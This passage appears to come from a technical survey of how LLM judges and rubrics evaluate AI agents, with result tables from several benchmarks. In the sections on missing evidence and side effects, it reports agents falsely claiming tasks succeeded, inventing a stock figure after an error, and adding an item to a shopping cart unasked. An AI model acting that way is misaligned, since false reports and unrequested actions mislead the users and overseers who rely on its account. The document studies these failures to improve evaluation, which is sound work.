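| Instruction following | 74.2% | 85.5% | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2% | 84.4% | 55.6% | 89.2% |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 58.7% | 92.6% |
| Chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 61.3% | 79.7% |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 31.3% | 95.0% |

The human rubric raises accuracy by 8 to 11 points on instruction following, where the request states most of the requirements, and by 64 to 66 points on safety. Across all the models and methods tested, accuracy on the safety pairs was 25% to 39% with self-written rubrics and 89% to 95% with human ones. Only about 80 of the 1,147 pairs concern safety, but the gap is too large to be chance.

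In one of these pairs, a user asked for a detailed description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric required a brief, respectful refusal. The generated rubric rewarded sensory detail and had no criterion for refusing, so the judge preferred the response that complied.

The generated rubrics don't seem to have caused the low accuracy on safety, because it was just as low without them. With no rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 was right on 33.8% of the safety pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 32.9%. Writing a rubric raised DeepSeek's accuracy on chat from 26.5% to 61.3% but barely changed its accuracy on safety. Its rubrics seem to leave out the same things it misses when judging without one.

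The instructions for writing the rubrics may also be part of the problem. The prompt used for the table calls for a checklist of whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives". It mentions implicit constraints, but its examples are answering every part of a question and keeping track of the context. It doesn't mention that a request might be harmful or impossible. Adding one sentence to the prompt might close much of the gap, but Zhang and colleagues don't report trying this.

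### Requirements that nobody set

A model can also make the opposite mistake by adding phantom criteria, as it did for the Jakarta hotel search and the Nashville concert. In a third example from Rosset and colleagues, a user wanted to search LinkedIn for computer vision jobs in Seattle posted in the past week, then find the latest free Stanford course on the subject. The old rubric gave four points for detailed listings of the top jobs, including their requirements, and two for details such as the course's start date and syllabus. The agent earned none of these six points and failed, but it earned 8 out of 8 under the improved rubric.

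Rosset and colleagues fixed this by instructing the model to include only what the task makes necessary and never to grade an agent on information the user didn't ask for. The improved LinkedIn rubric still gives three points for presenting each job's title, company and posting date, which the user didn't explicitly request either. Most people would expect a list of jobs to include titles and companies, but not full requirements. The model has to infer where that expectation ends, just as it has to infer that elderly walkers need somewhere to sit.

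For this reason, a prompt that encourages the model to think of unstated requirements will produce more good guesses and more bad ones. Zhang and colleagues compared five published methods, including CheckEval, which writes long rubrics, and RocketEval, which writes short ones. If a human rubric has five criteria, CheckEval's rubrics cover roughly one more of them than RocketEval's do, but they also contain almost eight more criteria that match nothing in the human rubric. Some of those eight may be sensible, but a judge will still mark every attempt on them.

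Phantom criteria can turn a pass into a fail, as in the LinkedIn example, but their effect on a ranking depends on the other attempts. If every agent misses the extra criteria, the order stays the same. If one agent includes links and prices in all its answers, it moves up even though its users may not care about either.

Adding detail to existing criteria carries the same risk. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to expand expert-written criteria with qualifiers and examples, then measured how closely Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on long research reports matched those of human experts. The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. With yes-or-no verdicts, the expansion lowered macro F1 from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Short examples in the experts' own criteria raised it by one to three points. The model's additions had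 probably changed what the criteria required, so Gemini and the experts were judging the reports against different requirements.

Chen and colleagues cite a case in which simple generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another test for judges, from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

### Testing agents on what users don't say

Agents overlook unstated requirements too. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) measures how often they do so in 205 scenarios, each set on a simulated iPhone where the agent can inspect and change settings. The user's request is short, and the rubric contains requirements that the request doesn't mention but that the agent could discover by exploring the phone.

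In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The phone is playing in stereo, so each listener would hear only one channel, and the balance is set well to the right, so one earbud would be much louder. After connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch to mono and centre the balance. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to press play again.

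Other scenarios involve irreversible actions, privacy and accessibility. A request to delete old documents to free up space, for example, doesn't cover files that have no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios and, on average, 72.7% of the requirements in each scenario. Newer models may do better. These figures don't show how often agents fail on ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

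The study tests agents rather than rubric writers, but the AirPods scenario shows a limit on any rubric written from the request alone. A model writing the rubric can't know that this phone's audio balance is off-centre. It could still write a broader criterion, such as "both people can hear the whole podcast at a similar volume", and leave the judge to check the settings. Giving models only the 205 requests and comparing their rubrics with the hidden ones would test whether they can write such criteria.

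Judges seem to apply an implicit requirement about as well as any other once someone has written it down. Sharma and colleagues had experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions. Many of the criteria are implicit, meaning that a well-informed person would expect the point even though the question doesn't ask for it. For instance, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs. Nine experts and three judge models marked reports from three AI research systems against these criteria.

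Implicit criteria accounted for most of the mismatches between the judges and the experts. But they are also one of the two largest categories, and a large category can produce many mismatches even if its mismatch rate is low. When Sharma and colleagues adjusted for category size, the rate was slightly higher for criteria about citations and about combining information from several sources than for implicit criteria.

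Implicit requirements, together with criteria about combining information, accounted for 45% to 50% of the research systems' failures. Most of the failures on implicit requirements involved optional criteria, which separate an excellent report from an adequate one. A generated rubric that omitted those criteria would still identify many bad reports but would rank the good ones less reliably.

### Supplying the missing conventions

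For the 14 cases, Ding proposes adding context about the field or website to the task description, so that the model has it when writing the rubric. This takes little work, and because Ding's system reuses each rubric for similar tasks, one note about date formats could improve many scores. But Ding didn't rerun the cases with the added context, so nobody knows how many it would fix. Adding the context also requires someone to know that the convention matters.

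As a remedy, Dhole showed the model expert rubrics for similar questions, which helped somewhat. Such examples can teach a model what a profession usually expects, such as asking about warning signs before giving health advice. They are less likely to contain the quirks of a particular website, and a new field may have no expert rubrics to retrieve.

The evidence is strongest for expert-written criteria. Human rubrics helped every judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and the safety results suggest that much of the benefit comes from requirements that the request doesn't state. Experts might not need to write the whole rubric. They could list a field's conventions once and let a model write the criteria that follow directly from each request. That would focus their time on what models do worst, but the experiment didn't test this approach. It compared only complete rubrics and random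 selections from the human ones.

A model can also search for criteria missing from its own rubric. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has one model write an answer that meets every criterion so far. Another model, which sees only the task and the answer, lists what is still missing, and those gaps become new criteria. To limit bad additions, the system then removes any criterion that an evasive answer could satisfy or that a weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than a stronger model's. The rank correlation between scores from the resulting rubrics and scores from expert rubrics was about 9% higher than the best alternative method achieved.

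That last check could backfire on requests like the savings question. The rubric needs the criterion "Asks for the missing interest rate," but the check could remove it because an evasive answer could satisfy it by only asking a question. The check could remove a criterion that rewards refusal for the same reason. A person should therefore review what the system removes as well as what it keeps.

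Some conventions apply to almost every task, so they don't have to be in each rubric. Rosset and colleagues separately check every attempt for lasting changes that the user didn't request. In one attempt, the user wanted to compare the shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart. A rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do uninvited, but a general rule against unrequested lasting changes covers all attempts.

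### When people have different conventions

All of these remedies depend on knowing which convention is right. Anyone can look up some conventions, such as a website's date format, and if raters disagree about one of these, at least one rater is mistaken. Other conventions depend on what a particular user wants, and even researchers who build judges disagree about them.

One such convention is what a model should do when a request lacks information. The human rubric for the savings question requires the model to ask rather than guess. Rosset and colleagues count asking as success, and they fail an agent that makes an assumption only if the result doesn't match what the user intended. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter don't let agents ask, because people often use assistants for background tasks and don't want interruptions. The same attempt could pass under one standard and fail under another.

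The papers also differ on unrequested information. Sharma and colleagues expect an explanation of a treatment to include side effects even if nobody asked about them, while Rosset and colleagues tell their rubric writer never to grade an agent on information the user didn't request. Each rule suits its setting, because people who request a research report expect the writer to know what matters, but a user who sends an agent to find a concert may only want the concert. A developer who applies either rule in the wrong setting will get phantom criteria or missing ones.

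*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria from several points of view, including those of a domain expert and an educator. The expert prompt covers whether an answer reflects how people in the field actually work and whether its terminology is precise. An educator might prefer plain words. Collecting more points of view doesn't settle how to weigh them. The educator's criteria should probably count for more in an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents, but the expert's should count for more in a technical manual.

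Benchmarks largely avoid the problem by dropping disputed requirements. The reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' study kept only criteria that both annotators supported, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if their experts agreed unanimously. This makes the remaining requirements fairer but the benchmarks poor guides to cases where reasonable people disagree. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that expectations may vary with culture, age and technical background in ways their scenarios don't capture.

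The most relevant raters are therefore people like those who will use the agent. If they still disagree, a developer can ask what each rater expected, group the raters by their answers, and correlate the judge's scores with each group's scores to see which group they match more closely. Suppose half of the raters want the agent to estimate their savings and half want it to ask about the interest rate. The two responses could get the same average score, which would reflect neither group's view.

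## Ambiguous observations and missing evidence

A judge can have sound criteria and still lack the evidence to apply them. Ding attributes 12 of the 50 disagreement cases to observations that confused the judge, such as pages with stray HTML or error codes from online services. Whether an observation is confusing depends partly on what else the judge can see.

### What the judge receives

For each step of an attempt, *AgentRewardBench* includes the agent's action and its reason for taking it, along with a screenshot, the page's code and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and wording. When an agent calls an online service instead of opening a page, it observes the service's reply, which may be data or an error code. Codes in the 400s usually indicate a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s usually indicate a fault on the server.

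Screenshots, page code and the agent's reasons can each mislead a judge. A screenshot shows only the visible part of the page. Page code often includes text that the browser keeps hidden, such as a ready-made "no rooms available" notice, so a judge working from the code might conclude that a hotel is full when it isn't. If the agent misread the page, its reasons will be wrong too.

Judges also receive different parts of the record. Rosset and colleagues compare three of them:

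| Judge | Screenshots | Agent's actions | Agent's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | All, up to a limit | No | Yes |
| WebJudge | The most relevant | Yes | No |
| Universal Verifier | The most relevant for each criterion | Yes | Yes |

Ding's judge receives much less, only one step at a time.

### An error that the next step fixes

Suppose an agent has to look up stock levels through an online service. At its third step it leaves out the warehouse's region, and the service returns a 400 error. At the fourth step it adds the region and gets the data. Another agent makes the same mistake, ignores the error and reports an invented stock level. Their third steps are identical, so a judge that sees only that step has no basis for scoring them differently, and it can't be fair to the agent that recovers without being too generous to the one that doesn't.

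Ding's rubric for supply-chain tasks gives 15% of the weight to error handling, which means recovering from error codes in the 400s and 500s. Recovery takes two steps, and neither shows it alone. The first contains only the error, and the second looks like an ordinary successful call unless the agent mentions the error in its thoughts. An agent that explains its correction could therefore outscore one that makes the same correction silently.

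The judge's confidence figure doesn't solve this, because it mostly reflects relevance, and an error code is very relevant to error handling. Suppose the judge gives the third step a 1 with full confidence and the other three steps a 5 with a confidence of 0.1. The formula in Ding's appendix then gives the agent that recovered about 1.9 for error handling, and Ding's filter, which requires 2.5, would reject the attempt.

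Ding suggests cleaning up observations before passing them to the judge. That could remove stray HTML, but the judge would still need the surrounding steps to determine what happened next.

### Unclear, missing and false evidence

An isolated error message is unclear evidence because the judge can't tell what it means. A judge can also have no evidence, or treat the agent's claims as evidence.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a simulated customer-support desk to measure how missing evidence affects a judge. A program inserted faults into correct attempts, so Mohammadi knew which of the 400 attempts were faulty. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

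The judge couldn't have detected any of these faults, although the result looks like partial success. Its input was the same as for the original, correct attempts, so it flagged those equally often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of correct attempts a judge flags from the share of faulty attempts it flags, which gives zero here. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct attempts. Faults on real websites are probably harder to recognise than ones a program inserts into a simple simulation.

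Some evidence is never recorded. In one phone attempt that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent used a pop-up menu to add songs to a playing queue but never opened the queue, so no screenshot shows whether the songs are in it.

*AgentRewardBench* describes two judges that each accepted an agent's false claim. In one case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one. The judge, which had no screenshot, agreed. In the other case, an agent tried several times to filter a list by an ID number and failed, but wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the attempt.

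People make the same mistake. One of Rosset and colleagues' outside raters gave an agent credit for listing the services at some UPS pick-up points because the services sounded normal for UPS. The rater later checked the screenshots again and found that none showed those services.

A developer investigating a wrong verdict can start by checking whether the judge's input contains the deciding fact. If it doesn't, a better rubric won't help. The developer also needs to know what the human raters saw. *AgentRewardBench*'s annotators could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough, but its judges could not. Some disagreements between annotators and judges may therefore come from this difference in evidence rather than from errors by the rubric or the judge.

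### Failures that the site caused

When an attempt fails, the judge may also have to decide whether the agent could have avoided the failure. In the process score, Rosset and colleagues don't penalise an agent for a login wall, a CAPTCHA, a closed business, a sold-out product or a search with no matching results. They do penalise it for choosing the wrong item, reasoning badly, inventing facts, ignoring an available filter or giving up after one failed attempt. If the agent gets around the obstacle and finds the right result elsewhere, the attempt succeeds.

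The same screen can appear whether or not the agent made a mistake. An empty page of search results may mean that no hotel is available, or that the agent typed the wrong dates. Earlier steps can usually settle this because they show what the agent typed. A server error is harder to judge. If the fault was temporary, a second try might have worked, and the agent gave up too soon. If the site was down all day, the agent did nothing wrong. When the agent tried only once, its record doesn't show which is true.

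Rosset and colleagues' rules don't fully resolve this case. An agent gets full process marks if it clearly reports a blocked site and tries no alternative, but loses marks for giving up after a single failure. Two careful judges could therefore apply different rules to the same error page. Comparing attempts by other agents at about the same time would help, since the site was probably at fault if it blocked all of them.

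### How the Universal Verifier uses screenshots

Rosset and colleagues argue that a model may overlook the important screenshot if it is given all of them at once, and may never receive it if it is given only the last few. Their verifier therefore chooses screenshots separately for each criterion.

In one task, the user wanted the agent to go to Amazon and buy the men's face wash that GQ or Men's Health ranked highest. A model rated each of the 14 screenshots for its relevance to three criteria: identifying the face wash, finding it on Amazon, and progress towards buying it. The tenth screenshot scored 10, 0 and 0 on these criteria, and the last scored 0, 6 and 10. The verifier keeps the highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion, up to a set number. In a tie it keeps the later one, which is more likely to show the current state of the page. A model then extracts the evidence from each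 chosen screenshot.

The verifier scores the rubric twice, once from the text of the agent's actions and once with the images. Rosset and colleagues added the text-only pass because a model given the images may use them to justify a claim the agent had no basis for. If the two sets of scores differ, a claim needs checking, and if an image contradicts the agent, the image takes precedence. In one attempt, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%. The verifier caught the error because the research abstract on the agent's screen gave 2.8%.

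Missing evidence needs a different rule because it can support a claim or undermine it. If an agent looks through a business's pages, sees no way to book and reports that online booking isn't available, the verifier accepts the claim. If an agent names the top team in the NHL's Western Conference after checking only one of its two divisions, the verifier rejects the answer. The verifier distinguishes these cases by whether what the agent didn't see is commonly known to exist. This works for hockey divisions, but the verifier is unlikely to have information about a small hotel's booking page that the home page doesn't link to.

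The method takes many model calls, though fewer than scoring every step on every criterion. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls. Ding's method would need 235 calls for 47 steps and five criteria.

### What adding evidence did for earlier judges

*AgentRewardBench* tested how a judge's input affects its verdicts. Six experts labelled 1,302 attempts by four agents, and the benchmark compared the verdicts of 12 judges with those labels. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts that each judge passed were failures. The simplest design made one call to a model with the agent's steps and the final page. It generally did better than two older designs, one that also used only the final page and one that used a model's summary of how the page changed at each step.

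The benchmark then varied what the simple judge, running on GPT-4o mini, saw of the final page. It always had the web addresses and the agent's actions and reasons:

| Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6% |
| Yes | No | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| No | Yes | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8% |
| No | No | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7% |

The judge did no better with both views of the page than with one, and *AgentRewardBench* concludes that extra information distracts it. But the F1 scores in the top three rows differ by about one point, which could be chance, and the test used one small model. In the last row, where the judge had no view of the page, its F1 was only four to five points lower. It therefore seems to have relied heavily on the agent's own account, which would explain why it accepted false claims.

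The 70% limit on precision also partly reflects how rarely the agents succeeded. Experts passed only about 27% of the attempts, so a judge had many failures it could pass by mistake. Wang and colleagues' most accurate judge had a precision of 87.6%, but 53% of their phone attempts succeeded. If it passed the same shares of successes and failures in a set where 27% succeeded, its precision would also be about 70%. Its recall would still be higher, at 96.3% compared with 83.1% for the most precise judge in *AgentRewardBench*. Rosset and colleagues' expert also disputed some of the older labels.

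### How many screenshots a judge needs

Wang and colleagues ran larger input tests on their 931 phone attempts. They took their simple prompt, which normally includes up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots, and reduced the images to only the last one:

| Model | Last screenshot only | Up to 48 screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.7% | 84.9% |
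| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 86.0% |

The last screenshot is enough for most verdicts, but not when the agent finishes the task and then moves to another screen. The reported gain from the extra screenshots is 2.4 to 7.0 points, although the published accuracies imply a gain of 2.2 points for GLM-4.6V.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more images and sharper ones. In the next test, every row has the same total number of pixels:

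| Screenshots | Pixels in each | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| 12 | 1/4 | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.5% | 86.7% |

Accuracy was highest in the middle of the table. Three screenshots can miss an important step, while images at 1/64 of full size may be too small to read. Only 12 of the 931 attempts had more than 48 screenshots. For nearly all the others, the judge saw the same images in the bottom row as in the row above, only smaller, so the bottom row doesn't show that too many images confuse a judge.

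The method of choosing screenshots made little difference. With a limit of eight, GPT-5-mini was right on 89.6% of attempts when the screenshots were evenly spaced, and on 89.3% when a program selected for moments such as typing or switching apps.

Text could replace some of the screenshots for GPT-5-mini. Adding the agent's reasoning and a list of the elements on each screen to three full-size screenshots raised its accuracy from 87.3% to 90.1%, nearly as high as with 12 screenshots. Qwen gained only 0.3 points. An agent's reasoning can therefore help a judge on average, even though it sometimes contains false claims.

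### Better design or a better model

The simple prompt also did well against more elaborate judges. Wang and colleagues adapted five existing methods, including two from the phone benchmark A3, and ran each with five models:

| Method | Main evidence | Accuracy across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Actions and up to 48 small screenshots | 84.9% to 90.9% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen elements and a summary of the steps | 82.8% to 89.3% |
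| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked | 80.1% to 90.6% |
| AndroidArena | Text of actions and screen elements | 79.0% to 88.2% |
| A3, necessary steps | Groups of screenshots, checked for each necessary step | 78.1% to 83.7% |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and screen elements | 76.4% to 83.8% |

The simple prompt was clearly more accurate in 15 of its 25 comparisons with another method on the same model, and clearly less accurate in none. AgentRewardBench's method ranked first with both GLM and Claude, but its 1.2-point lead in each case could be due to chance.

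These results seem to conflict with Rosset and colleagues' claim that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than its model. On their 140 in-house attempts, the verifier did agree better with human outcome labels than older judges running on the same model:

| Model | Older judge's kappa | Universal Verifier's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 (WebVoyager) | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.44 (WebJudge) | 0.59 |
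| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 (WebVoyager), 0.33 (WebJudge) | 0.68 |

But the choice of model matters about as much. Across seven models, the verifier's kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, a range about as large as most of the differences between the two columns. The team also developed the verifier on these 140 attempts, which favours its design.

Rosset and colleagues specifically credit the way the verifier scores screenshots. Their comparison can't isolate this effect, because the older judges also lack the verifier's two scoring passes, its separate check for side effects and its rubric. Elsewhere, the researchers credit the rubric with about half of the improvement. A direct test would keep the rubric and change only how screenshots are selected, using evenly spaced ones instead.

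Wang and colleagues tested WebJudge, which rates every screenshot for relevance, as the Universal Verifier does. They didn't test the Universal Verifier itself. With GPT-5-mini, WebJudge judged 87.6% of the phone attempts correctly, 3.1 percentage points below the simple prompt (95% interval 0.9 to 5.4), and used 20 times as much text and image data.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. Many phone tasks end in a visible state, such as a new folder or a changed setting. Web tasks often end in a written answer, and one wrong figure can make the attempt fail. The Universal Verifier found about one false or unsupported claim per attempt by the small agent Fara-7B on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks. Checking images against each claim is therefore more useful for web tasks. For short phone tasks, the evidence favours using a good model with a dozen or more readable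 screenshots.

### Judges that inspect the result themselves

No screenshot can show whether an agent saved a file if the screen looks the same either way. Some newer judges therefore open the app or website after the agent has finished. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one that starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If the visual record is inconclusive, it can run commands, check files and settings, or operate the computer itself.

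*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that could use tools and inspect the environment with judges that only read the record, on 516 attempts at search, database, file and office tasks. This access raised F1 by an average of 0.13, but only to 0.72. Inspecting the result gives a judge more evidence, but the judge still has to decide what to check and interpret what it finds.

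*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies which checks a judge should make. The paper's judge lists conditions for success and marks each as met, violated or unresolved. It sends unresolved conditions to a second model, which inspects the live environment and reports back, at most twice. In one example, the agent had to add notes to every slide in a presentation. GPT-5.4, as the judge, asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge looked for a single slide without notes and stopped when it found one, because that showed the task was incomplete.

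The table shows how often several judges matched the result of an automatic test:

| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, screenshots only (ZeroGUI) | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| Small model, can inspect | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, can inspect | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Small model, trained to inspect | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

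The small model is Qwen3-VL-4B in each case. Inspection helped it mainly on web tasks, while training it to choose its checks helped most on desktop tasks, the only kind it had trained on. GPT-5.4 did almost as well on desktop tasks without special training. The smaller differences in the phone and web columns are uncertain because each column covers only 100 attempts.

Programs rather than people supplied these reference labels, so agreement with them doesn't show agreement with a human ranking. Such programs can be too strict. In *AgentRewardBench*, the official tests passed only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful. One test rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had put the park's name in a full sentence.

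Inspection can also change what the judge is checking. Opening a menu or closing a window may discard unsaved work, so Wang, Lu and colleagues allowed only one inspection of each finished attempt during training. Repeating the agent's actions doesn't always recreate the same state. For testing, they kept only attempts that gave the same result when repeated six times, which left out the least stable cases.

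Live websites are harder still because they change on their own, so Shi and colleagues left shopping and travel out of their search tasks. If a judge checked the Legoland Hotel a week after the agent did, a cancellation might have freed a room. The agent's screenshot of the sold-out notice would then be better evidence than the live site.

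## Repairing a rubric and testing the repair

The hotel rubric from Ding's system could penalise an agent for correctly reporting that the Legoland Hotel was full. A developer who notices this can add a condition that the criteria for the form and the confirmation count only if the hotel has a room. The same attempt then scores higher when the judge scores it again, but that proves little, because the developer designed the change to raise that score. The new rubric might also score an agent too highly if it searched for the wrong dates and mistakenly reported that the hotel was full.

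A better test uses attempts the developer hasn't seen. The judge scores them with the old rubric and the new one, and the developer compares both sets of scores with human judgements that weren't used to revise the rubric. Scoring the same attempts with both rubrics matters because agreement with humans could otherwise rise only because the new attempts are easier to rank.

Ding writes that richer task descriptions could address all three main causes of disagreement, but the main results don't include a retest with richer descriptions. In a small pilot, altering 30 descriptions lowered the correlation with experts by 0.04 to 0.06.

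### Rewriting criteria without human labels

Human judgements are expensive, so it would help if judges could find and fix unclear criteria themselves. Han and Kim's October 2026 experiment tested this with a procedure that uses no human labels. The procedure brought judges closer to one another but not to people. Claude Opus 5.5 first splits a rubric into separate criteria. Five judges then mark sample work on each criterion, and a program counts how often each pair of judges disagrees. The program selects the most disputed criteria, up to five and never more than half of the list.

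The model rewrites each selected criterion once. Its input includes the work the judges disagreed on, the reasons they gave, and, where possible, examples of work that all five judges passed or all five failed.

An improvement after these edits wouldn't show that it matters which criteria the model rewrites, because almost any added detail might help. Han and Kim therefore had the same model rewrite an equal number of criteria drawn at random from those the program had not selected. The table shows the results on news summaries, where three experts had rated each summary. Agreement among judges is Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with experts is Kendall's tau for the judges' average score:

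| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Split into a list of criteria | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| List with the disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| List with other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Original rewritten once as a whole | 0.570 | 0.501 |

The judges clearly agreed more with each other after the model rewrote the disputed criteria, but not after it rewrote other criteria. However, they agreed most with the experts when the model left the disputed criteria alone. The difference in agreement with the experts between the two rewritten lists was 0.022, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. The difference was in the same direction on the medical conversations and the chat dialogues, but it could be chance there too.

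The medical results provide little evidence about the method, because the model rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the test items. Three of the five judges were also Claude models, like the model that did the rewriting, so they may have interpreted its wording more consistently than other judges would.

### How judges can agree more without agreeing with people

Suppose a criterion is "the agent reports whether a room is available", and an agent correctly reports that the hotel is full. Three of five judges pass the agent, as the user does, and two fail it because it found no room. Four of the ten possible pairs of judges agree. The model then rewrites the criterion to require an available room and its price. All five judges now fail the agent, so all ten pairs agree, but none of the judges agrees with the user.

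If the model had chosen the other meaning, all five judges would have agreed with the user. The judges' disagreement shows that the criterion has two meanings, but not which one people intended. Over many criteria, good and bad guesses can cancel out, so that the judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

Averaging may also contribute. Han and Kim compared the experts with the average of five judges, which already cancels some of the differences between the judges. Removing those differences from the individual scores may therefore have little effect on the average.

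Some faults can be fixed without guessing what people want. One medical criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed this criterion, then recorded a pass. The negative wording seems to have caused the error, and a developer could rephrase the criterion without collecting any labels. New human judgements would still help check that the rephrasing hadn't changed the meaning.

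Ding also controlled for computation by testing a judge that used fixed, generic criteria and made as many calls as the rubric system. Its correlation with experts was 0.68, compared with 0.64 for one call without a rubric and 0.71 to 0.75 for generated rubrics without the filter. Extra computation could therefore account for between a third and just over half of the gain from unfiltered rubrics.

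### Edits that helped and edits that hurt

Huynh and colleagues changed the judge's rubric but kept the human ratings made with the original. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on essays from three school assignments and on InfoBench's yes-or-no questions.

The biggest improvement on InfoBench came from asking about each criterion in a separate call. They then added background from the graders' instructions, where it existed, and three examples that people had scored high, middling and low. The table shows what these additions did to Kendall's tau with human ratings, when the judge was already using separate calls:

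| Work and criterion | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays, word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Essays about a set text, content | 0.610 | 0.676 | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| InfoBench, all questions | 0.464 | 0.471 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

GPT-4o improved significantly on all 13 essay criteria. Llama improved significantly on two and got significantly worse on three, so an edit that helps one judge can hurt another. Neither change was significant on InfoBench. Huynh and colleagues point out that the InfoBench examples didn't answer the same questions as the work being marked, while the essay examples came from the same assignment.

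More examples sometimes helped when the judge gave an overall score. The original essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 examples, and cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on the persuasive essays. On one of the other assignments, the same cut raised tau from 0.629 to 0.644. Only the persuasive essay examples included explanations of their scores, which may be why removing some of them lowered tau.

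People had scored the essay examples, so the examples showed GPT-4o how people apply the criteria, whereas Han and Kim's examples showed only what the judges already agreed on. This difference may be why the essay edits improved agreement with people, although the two studies also used different judges to score different work.

Editing the judge's rubric can't do much when people disagree among themselves. On InfoBench, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.79 with the human average when all three raters gave the same score, 0.56 when two did, and 0.22 when all three differed. A developer looking for faults to repair will learn more from the cases where all three raters agreed.

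### When people and judges use different rubrics

A repair can also leave people and the judge with different kinds of rubric. For example, people may have given overall ratings before the developer switched the judge to separate criteria. Huynh and colleagues tested this in both directions. The table gives tau for GPT-4o, and the last column compares people's overall ratings with people's ratings on separate criteria:

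| Work | Judge overall, people by criterion | Judge by criterion, people overall | People on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 0.574 | 0.401 | 0.591 |
| Essays about a set text, first assignment | 0.691 | 0.682 | 0.656 |
| Essays about a set text, second assignment | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.681 |
| InfoBench | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.534 |

GPT-4o did better when it gave the overall score and people marked the criteria, by a wide margin on the persuasive essays and InfoBench. Llama had the opposite result on both assignments about a set text, so this isn't a general rule.

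The method of combining the criteria may explain part of the gap on essays. One essay beat another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. People gave whole numbers, which often tie, and a tie on one criterion doesn't prevent a win. The judge's scores were averages weighted by the probability of each answer, so they rarely tied. If one essay led by a full point on three criteria and trailed by 0.01 on the fourth, neither would win.

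The last column shows that even human ratings agree only moderately between the two kinds of rubric, partly because the rubrics cover different things. The overall rubric for persuasive essays excluded spelling and grammar, while the separate criteria included them. A developer who switches the judge from one kind of rubric to the other should check what the old human ratings covered before blaming the judge for a lower correlation.

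### Repairs that use human ratings

Human ratings can also show which criteria matter. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose and weight criteria. Given a task description and a small set of rated work, a model produces 17 candidate measures, including ten single criteria and five rubrics with described levels. The system adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing measures, keeps the 30 that seem most relevant and runs them on the rated work.

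A regression then gives each candidate a weight proportional to its correlation with the human ratings. The system keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, fits the regression again, and removes any generated measure whose weight is negative. For the hotel rubric, this method could show that people care far more about the right dates than about redundant clicks, but it couldn't add a criterion for the dates if no candidate covered them.

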